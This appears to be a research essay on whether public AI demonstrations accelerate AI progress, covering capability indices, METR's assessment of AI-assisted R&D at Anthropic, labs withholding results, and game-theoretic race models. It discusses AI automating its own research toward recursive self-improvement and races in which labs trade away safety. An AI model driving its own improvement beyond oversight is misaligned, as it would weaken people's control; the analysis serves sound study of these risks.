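The evidence so far has mostly covered how much followers spent, whom they hired and what they copied after a demonstration. AI also has several direct measures of progress. If demonstrations sped up the field, these measures should rise more steeply some time afterwards.

### When a bend should appear

The delay between a demonstration and its effect on progress depends on what followers gained from it. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, investors took months to put more money into AI companies. Developers then had to install chips, train a model and test it. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4 seven months after finishing its training. So most of the improvement in public models from the money ChatGPT attracted would have come gradually, in 2024 or later. Followers can use knowledge sooner. DeepSeek showed its first reasoning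 model ten weeks after OpenAI's o1.

A speedup could also be too small to detect with any of the measures below. With the exponent of 0.5 used earlier, 30% more inputs make progress in a field about 14% faster.

### Computing power and efficiency

Before about 2010, the computing power used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every 20 months. Within a few years it was doubling about every six months. This is the clearest acceleration near 2012, but too few large systems existed at the time to show whether it began before or after AlexNet.

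The computation used in training grew nearly sixfold a year from AlexNet (about 5 × 10¹⁷ calculations) to GPT-3 (about 3 × 10²³). It then grew a little over fourfold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (around 2 × 10²⁵, by outside estimates). Growth therefore didn't speed up after GPT-3. But GPT-3 was unusually large for its time, which makes the earlier rate look faster and the later one slower.

Developers also find ways to get the same result with less computing power. Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold gain in efficiency for image recognition between 2012 and 2019, or 1.7-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues of about threefold a year for 2012 to 2023, and calculates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold a year.

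These numbers measure different things, so the steep acceleration they appear to show may not be real. The threefold estimate covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, while the highest estimate includes later stages. The highest estimate also depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of computing power for the ability they got, so the next model to match one of them looked extremely efficient by comparison. Distillation probably adds to the effect, since it lets developers copy an existing ability with little computing power. A single average for 2012 to 2023 can't show whether efficiency improved faster after GPT-3 or ChatGPT.

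### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Test scores measure capability more directly, but models soon get nearly everything right on most tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* deals with this by putting many tests on one scale. Each model gets an ability score and each test a difficulty score, and a computer finds the scores that best fit the actual results. Two models that never took the same test are still comparable if other models link their tests. Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These are some of the models that held the record when they came out:

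| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

According to Epoch AI, the top score rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning and by 14 points a year among reasoning models. The analysis starts with GPT-4, so it can't show whether progress sped up after 2012 or 2020.

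In the year after ChatGPT, the record score rose by only 0.3 points over almost 12 months. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the true gain could be larger. Spending and share prices responded strongly to ChatGPT during this period, but most of the movement in scores came from other companies catching up with GPT-4. Another company's model took 50 weeks to pass GPT-4's score, while DeepSeek's R1 passed o1-mini's after 19 weeks.

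AI progress seems to have sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted the performance of later models. Progress sped up on three of the measures. For those three, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Some smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the change may have been more gradual.

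The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed none. However, it had only about a year of data on models without reasoning, which makes any speed-up hard to detect.

The bend coincides with o1, but the timing doesn't show that demonstrating o1 publicly caused it. The steeper line begins with o1-mini, which OpenAI had built before any outsider could react. OpenAI also set 10 of the 13 records on that line, while Google set two and Anthropic one. If OpenAI had continued its research but announced o1 a few months later, much of the line might look the same. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the acceleration began in April 2024, five months before o1's release.

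Extra money is also an unlikely explanation for such a large change. With an exponent of 0.5, going from 6 points a year to 14 would take inputs about 5.4 times their previous trend, since (14/6)² ≈ 5.4, but corporate investment in AI rose by only about a quarter in 2024. A better training method explains the change more easily, because it makes every chip and researcher more productive. ChatGPT may still have helped pay for the research that led to that method.

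### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long people take to do each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that this time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, or grew roughly threefold a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year.

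These data go back to 2019, before GPT-3. In the earlier Epoch estimate, growth sped up once, becoming 40% faster in October 2024. There is no obvious speedup soon after GPT-3 or ChatGPT, but the data include few models from before GPT-4, so a modest one could easily go undetected.

Recent time horizons are very uncertain because METR had few tasks long enough to test the best models. Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure.

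METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities that are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that models did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

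Work inside AI companies may be progressing more slowly than the tests suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at an 80% success rate and found that estimates based on METR's tests and the ECI were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that the gap was widening, so the tests may exaggerate how much real work has sped up. A constant gap wouldn't have this effect, because a horizon that is always 33 times too long still doubles on the same schedule.

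### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, after Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures that remained:

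| | Speed of progress (March 2024 to October 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | about 2 (1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise METR) |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI, since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same index with models from all developers | 1.4 |

All of this applies to well-specified tasks. The figure across all developers was lower, which METR said may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

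METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors probably played a part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how much faster the researchers themselves would have to be for total progress to double. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and the calculation assumes that compute keeps growing at its old pace. If each normally contributes half of all progress, efficiency has to improve three times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If efficiency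 normally contributes two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Researchers also need chips for their experiments, so Cotra assumes that the speed of efficiency improvements grows with the square root of their labour. Improving two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, though people often misjudge their own productivity.

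### One acceleration or two

Anthropic's acceleration may not be a new phenomenon. In a comment added in November 2026 to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, whereas Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the frontier as a whole isn't moving at four times its original pace. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from training models to reason, but a year later.

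Epoch AI's scores fit this account fairly well. The record score followed the same straight line from late 2024 until June 2026, and no model released by mid-August had beaten Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, then by 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast, through the release of Fable 5. If the calculation stops 12 days earlier, which leaves out Fable 5, the second rate is only 1.3 times the first.

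Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single jump at the first Mythos model with no lasting change of pace, though he accepts that its public models alone could fit that pattern. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that it also fits a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

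AI companies' combined revenue can grow at an increasing rate even if each company's growth rate stays the same. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased.

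If nostalgebraist is right, some of Anthropic's acceleration could be a delayed response to o1, but if METR is right, most of it came from Anthropic's use of AI in research. Most of the evidence that might settle this is secret.

Either way, the effect of any single public event is now harder to detect. A demonstration that raised inputs by 30% would make research about 14% faster, while the speedup in METR's main measurement could be anywhere from 50% to 180%. Many demonstrations also happened in the same 12 months.

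AI's help with research also affects how much of an early lead the field keeps. Suppose ChatGPT put the field four weeks ahead in 2023, and progress later doubled in speed. If the doubling came on a fixed date for unrelated reasons, the lead would shrink to two weeks, because the field would then make the same progress in half the time. But if progress doubled because AI had become good enough to help with research, the doubling would also come four weeks early, and the field would keep the whole lead.

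### Whether the field is running out of ideas

Lu and colleagues believe the field is using up ideas it will need later, a problem that faster progress on tests could hide. In their study of computer-science papers, the number of ideas in use rose after each breakthrough and then declined, and the decline was steeper after the Transformer than after AlexNet.

To show that attention narrowed after 2017, they took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and calculated how unevenly papers used them. The measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists often use for incomes. If n topics appear in x₁, x₂, … xₙ papers, in order from the least to the most popular, then:

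G = 2 × (1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (n × total) − (n + 1) / n

It runs from 0, when all topics get equal attention, to nearly 1, when a few topics among many get almost all of it. A rise from 0.26 to 0.33 would occur if four topics sharing 100 papers went from a split of 12, 18, 26 and 44 to one of 10, 15, 24 and 51. The most popular topic would gain seven papers, and the other three would still have 49 between them.

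The coefficient stayed flat after AlexNet, so the claim that breakthroughs narrow attention across computer science depends on the rise after 2017. Even 2017 is a little early for the Transformer to be the cause, since its paper came out that June. Chatbots may have added to the later rise by leading many authors to use the same words in their abstracts, but they can't explain why the rise started.

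Lu and colleagues describe the typical newcomer to AI as mid-career, because researchers were most likely to switch at "age 31.8". This is odd because their methods count age from a researcher's first paper, so most people at 31.8 would be in their fifties.

Lu and colleagues count a noun as an idea once it appears in the titles or abstracts of at least ten papers in two consecutive years. They stop counting it after it fails that test for three years, but it can be counted again later. The results were similar when they used different software or counted phrases instead of single nouns.

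They then fitted a curve to the number of living ideas in each of three periods: before 2012, 2012 to 2017, and after 2017. The curve rises, levels off and then falls. It has six adjustable numbers, and the middle period has only about six yearly data points, so the curve would fit almost any pattern in that period. They also see an early decline in research on language models, but concede that they have too few years of data since 2022 to be sure. They can't apply their rule for which nouns count as ideas to 2025, because it depends on papers from 2026.

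Lu and colleagues also report that peer reviewers' confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 on a five-point scale in 2017 to 2.9 in 2025. A large increase in papers and new reviewers could well have caused this. But the data cover only one conference, ICLR, before 2021 and include dozens of others later, so part of the fall may reflect differences between conferences.

To see whether the pattern was limited to computer science, they repeated the count for structural biology, the study of the shapes of molecules. The count of new ideas there rose and fell twice between 2010 and 2025. The larger rise came with cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging frozen molecules that became much sharper in the 2010s. That rise had already peaked when the journal *Nature Methods* named the technique its method of the year in late 2015.

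The smaller rise began around late 2018, when AlphaFold first appeared at a contest for predicting protein shapes. AlphaFold did more to revive old ideas than to create new ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that it solved structures biologists had been stuck on and so reopened the research around them. The breakthrough restored some of the field's variety, which doesn't fit well with the idea that breakthroughs exhaust a field. New ideas started rising again in 2024, and nobody has established why.

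None of these counts measures progress. In AI, the share of new nouns fell after its post-Transformer peak, during the same years that capability gains more than doubled in speed. Describing reasoning models required few new words, because "reinforcement learning" and "chain of thought" were already in use before o1. Companies have also kept more of their methods secret, and unpublished methods don't appear in abstracts.

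Lu and colleagues could still be right about the longer term. A field that settles on one method may improve quickly at what that method does well, and progress sped up most on tests of maths and programming, which suit reinforcement learning. Any harm would appear later, if the method stops improving and too few people have been working on alternatives.

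## AI laboratories that hold results back

Counts of new ideas miss research that AI companies never publish. Since 2022 the leading companies have withheld finished models, training methods and evidence of how fast they are improving. They often say they do this because publishing would speed up other developers. A company may want to avoid that because it thinks faster progress is dangerous or because it wants to stay ahead.

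### Claude and GPT-4

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research without releasing it. In March 2023 it said that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up the field, and that it also tried to be careful about demonstrating new abilities. It released Claude the same month. ChatGPT had been out for 15 weeks by then, and Anthropic said the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

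Suppose Anthropic had released Claude in mid-August 2022, 15 weeks before ChatGPT, and set off the same boom. If the boom doubled the inputs to AI research, the earlier calculation for ChatGPT implies that the field would have ended up about four weeks further ahead. This estimate is probably too high, since few people had heard of Anthropic. Whatever delay Anthropic caused by holding Claude back, it also lost customers to OpenAI by doing so.

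Anthropic didn't stay behind the frontier for long. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the investor Dustin Moskovitz the impression that the company had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch, though it never made a firm public promise. In June 2024, its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model set a record on Epoch AI's capability index.

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gives many test results but no details about the model's size, chips, training data or training method. OpenAI said it withheld these details because of competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that safety wasn't yet as important a reason as competition.

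OpenAI also asked expert forecasters how to launch GPT-4 without speeding up the field too much. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and publicising it more quietly than GPT-3 would help. OpenAI added that a quiet launch may do little when people can easily try something new, which fits what happened with GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 had no obvious effect on how long rivals took to match it. OpenAI published GPT-3's settings, and the first comparable model came out a year later. OpenAI kept GPT-4's settings secret, and another company passed its score on Epoch AI's index after 50 weeks. This comparison is a poor test of secrecy, however, because other things changed too. GPT-4 was harder to match because it took roughly 70 times as much computation as GPT-3, but rivals had far more money and staff by 2023.

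### DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had toughened its internal review of papers and would delay publishing some strategically sensitive work on generative AI by six months. Nolan (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the company wanted to stop competitors from benefiting from its research. Competitors had already benefited from its 2022 paper on model size.

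Even a six-month embargo on a paper may not slow a rival much. If the paper would make the rival's research 10% faster, a six-month wait sets the rival back about 18 days. If the rival finds the idea by itself after two months, it loses only six days.

The embargo may also have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers. Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information to track 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 such staff for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only two for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026. Its share of the ten companies' hires in Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Fortune that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

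The only evidence linking the embargo to the departures is their timing, and it's weak. DeepMind's hiring ratio started falling from a peak in 2023, and figures for only the start and end of the period can't show whether it fell faster after the embargo. Current and former staff gave Fortune other reasons for the departures, including large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Some researchers also disliked the shift from open-ended science to improving Google's Gemini models.

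The companies people moved to are another reason for doubt. Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI keep many of their methods secret, so freedom to publish can't have been the main reason most people chose them. Anthropic does publish a lot of safety research, which may have mattered to some.

DeepMind was also still growing, so it may have gained specialists in language models and related systems overall. If two people joined for every one who left, it gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost. Fortune describes a net loss of expertise because they made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. DeepMind may still have lost its best ones, which the percentages wouldn't show. The specialists who left also took knowledge to their new employers, which an embargo on papers can't prevent.

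### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it wouldn't offer the model to the public, because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Anthropic gave access to a group of large companies, including Apple, Microsoft and its rival Google, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were meant to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

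Anthropic demonstrated the model without releasing it generally. It published test results and described some of the flaws, so every developer learned what such a model could do, but most couldn't use it, study its behaviour or train their own models on its answers (distillation). Restricting distillation may have been valuable, given how much American officials think Chinese companies rely on it.

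A week later OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model adapted for security work, and also limited it to vetted users. OpenAI can hardly have started the project that week, though it may have brought the announcement forward. The restriction on Mythos didn't keep Anthropic's progress from the public for long. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, which set a new record on Epoch AI's index.

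### The evidence METR couldn't publish

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether its findings depended on the removed material, which they did. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

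METR listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but couldn't describe, which according to Bot Mutiny included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A rival could plausibly use some of this. For example, if it knew which bottleneck Anthropic expected next, it could start working on that problem early.

METR's headline estimate was also a kind of demonstration. Other developers learned from it that using AI for research can probably make a company's models improve much faster, which gives them a reason to put more effort into using AI this way. Anthropic let METR publish this conclusion but withheld the details that might help someone act on it.

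Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and this takes a lot of trust because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to AI companies. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

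Anthropic's August risk report shows how a public version can mislead without being false. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research a lot, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with a private one that METR could also read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator.

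Readers of the public version could easily have imagined a much smaller number. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for AI-driven research. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but those models may already have crossed the threshold.

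On 27 November the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested METR's full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White called the missing information "highly commercially sensitive" and repeated that it could accelerate other developers. White also accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and described this as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

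The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. Anthropic's argument is weaker against this request, since a confidential copy would help rivals only if it leaked. Every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, but Anthropic had already accepted that risk with METR.

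### What a loss curve reveals

On the day Anthropic refused the committee, it published another set of closely guarded figures. It was following the example of OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen:

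loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came first, p₂ the probability it assigned to the second, and so on. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives GPT-4o's loss as about 0.904. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4o typically assigned the right token a probability of about 40%, since e^(−0.904) ≈ 0.40. At a loss of 0.70, that would rise to about 50%.

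Pachocki expects models to gain "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. This requires a shared measure, and he thought agreeing on safety measures was urgent enough to justify showing competitors where OpenAI stood.

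OpenAI published its pretraining loss figures to help slow the field down, but competitors also learned from them. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, or seven times as fast. Some people in AI had suspected that pretraining had stopped improving. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the curve as evidence from inside a closed laboratory that it hadn't. A company that had been putting its money elsewhere now has a reason to return to pretraining, so publishing the figures could also speed up the field.

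The curve doesn't show how OpenAI lowered the loss. Better data, a better network design, more computing power and a more efficient training algorithm can all lower it. Part of the drop may not be real. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it. The test text was a fairly small sample of OpenAI's own code.

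In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), answered on 4 December with the company's own curve. It goes back to the first Claude and includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model is clearly more capable than Anthropic's best public one. It also quotes Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, as saying that people often overestimate how much computing power the company uses. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, which may encourage rivals with fewer chips.

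Kaplan's main objection to relying on loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which companies do after pretraining. The figures that oaoage reports from his article show how much this matters. The capability scores are from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
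| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss hardly changed while the score rose 22 points. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below both reasoning models. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. So the sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's loss doesn't mean its models are improving seven times as fast.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 1.8 on it. If one splits the word into two tokens and the other into three, their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.6. Several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this wouldn't be hard. For now,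 Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own code as the test, so outsiders can compare only how steeply the two curves fall.

According to oaoage, Kaplan warns that a limit based on loss could push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a company could easily raise its model's loss without giving up much useful ability. He also worried that companies would keep discovering better methods while they waited, and he would prefer a cap on computing power.

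### Safety and competition

Secrecy can serve both safety and profit, so a company's stated reason for it is weak evidence of its motives. Decisions that put the company at a disadvantage are better evidence. Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot, which makes its safety explanation from that time fairly believable, although in 2022 it might not have had the chips or staff to serve millions of users. DeepMind's embargo was openly commercial. OpenAI cited both safety and competition for its secrecy about GPT-4, and Sutskever ranked competition first.

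Publishing the loss curves also disadvantaged the labs that did it, but possibly not by much. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, has no inside information but strongly suspects that METR's unredacted report contains Anthropic's loss figures. If he's right, Anthropic withheld the figures as too helpful to rivals, then published similar ones a month later, after OpenAI had done so. That would suggest either that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of publishing them or that it came to think the benefits of a shared measure outweighed the danger.

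Even a real sacrifice can be good for business. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% that day. They had been trading for less than two weeks, so the rise may have had other causes, but investors evidently didn't think the delay would ruin the company.

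### Whether secrecy has slowed a rival

Nobody has shown that any of these decisions slowed a rival. That would require knowing what the rival would have done with the withheld information, and rivals usually keep their plans secret too.

The best evidence comes from attempts to copy reasoning models. Because OpenAI kept its methods for o1 secret, DeepSeek had to find out for itself which approaches failed, and ByteDance had to do extra work because DeepSeek's first paper on R1 left out details. DeepSeek still had a model comparable to o1 after ten weeks, but nobody knows how much sooner it would have had one with OpenAI's instructions.

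DeepMind's embargo could provide a better test. Once a delayed paper comes out, researchers could check whether other laboratories had published the same idea or used it in an open model during the six months. If they often had, the embargo probably did little to slow rivals. If other laboratories adopted the idea only after DeepMind's paper appeared, the embargo probably delayed them. Researchers would need DeepMind to disclose which papers it had held back and for how long.

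## Arguments and models on publishing or withholding

Nobody has measured whether secrecy slows rival laboratories, so people deciding what to publish rely largely on theoretical models and informal estimates. In the best-known models, a laboratory that learns where its rivals stand may work less carefully, even if it learns nothing about how to build better AI.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team whose capability minus safety level is highest wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

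A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability matters more and skimping on safety helps a team less.

Suppose first that there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both then choose complete safety, and each has a 50% chance of winning, which gives it an expected value of 0.5. If one team lowered its safety to 0.9, it would win about 55% of the time, but a tenth of its wins would end in disaster, so its expected value would fall to 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495.

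If each team knows only its own capability, x, its best choice of safety level is s = x / (1 + e), or x/2 here. A weak team takes more risk because its safety level matters only if it wins, which it probably won't. The stronger team still wins every time, and the chance of disaster averages 33%.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader sets its safety level to the gap between them divided by e. Suppose e is 1, the leader's capability is 1.5 and the rival's is 1.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 1.0, and the rival could win by lowering its own safety below 0.2. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, which gives it a score of 1.2. The rival can't beat that even with no precautions, but the chance of disaster is 70%. Only a leader ahead by at least 1 can choose complete safety without letting the rival overtake it. Across all possible gaps, the chance of disaster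 averages 42%.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster (e = 1, µ = 2) | Chance of disaster (e = 0.5, µ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

The last column shows that knowing a rival's position doesn't always make things worse. With less enmity, a leader needs a gap of only 0.5 to be completely safe, and a leader that knows it has that gap has no reason to take risks.

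A public demonstration moves a race from the second row towards the third. AI companies already publish many test scores, and Amodei says the American ones are rarely more than a few months apart. In this model, a race is most dangerous when the gap is small and everyone can see it. But the model fixes each team's capability at the start, so a demonstration can't attract money or show a follower what to try. The model therefore describes how a demonstration might affect caution, but leaves out most of the ways a demonstration might speed up research.

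### When small leads don't decide the race

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck:

chance that team 1 wins = exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

Here k₁ and k₂ are the teams' scores, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A team 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and over 99% if m is 50.

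Luck can change whether public or private knowledge is safer. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer when m is below about 6, and private knowledge is safer above that. Two teams that know they are evenly matched will cut corners only if doing so is likely to win them the race, so when luck matters a lot, both become much more careful. A team that knows only that it is weak has less reason to change its behaviour.

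Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical races. The United States knew about the Soviet satellite programme but underestimated it, and President Eisenhower gave the American programme low priority. After the Soviets launched Sputnik in October 1957, he raised the American programme's priority, and an American satellite was in orbit within four months. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also boasted that year about how many long-range missiles his factories were making. The US Air Force already believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly, reaching 40 by 1961, when the Soviets had 4.

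The Americans sped up both after a real demonstration and during a period of false boasts. But these examples were chosen to illustrate the model, so they can't be used to test it. Four months is also too short to develop a satellite and rocket from nothing, so Sputnik probably sped up a programme that was already well advanced.

The early models also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk as well, teams become less careful, because each gets less of the benefit of its own caution. If both teams' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose a safety level up to 45% lower. This version is closer to AI, where several companies run powerful models at the same time.

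Small leads haven't decided much in AI so far. Anthropic let OpenAI release the first popular chatbot and still had the highest-scoring model about 19 months later. Small leads could matter more if the leading company uses its best model to speed up its own research, because a lead of a few months might then keep growing. Public knowledge of capabilities could then make the race more dangerous instead of safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too much on any one theoretical model, including their own.

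### Christiano's case for sharing

Paul Christiano's argument for openness directly addresses speed. In 2023 the team that later became METR was testing language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to work through a task in steps, and it asked him to explain publicly why he thought it should share more of what it learned. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) argued for publishing test tasks, results, descriptions of what agents do well and badly, and even some details of their design.

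Christiano's argument about speed relies on overhang. Companies were spending billions of dollars on bigger language models. If they were spending only millions on agents, many cheap improvements to agents would remain, and making some early would leave fewer for later. He guessed that speeding up progress by a day now through better agents would slow it by half a day later, though he thought anything from 0 to 0.9 days was reasonable.

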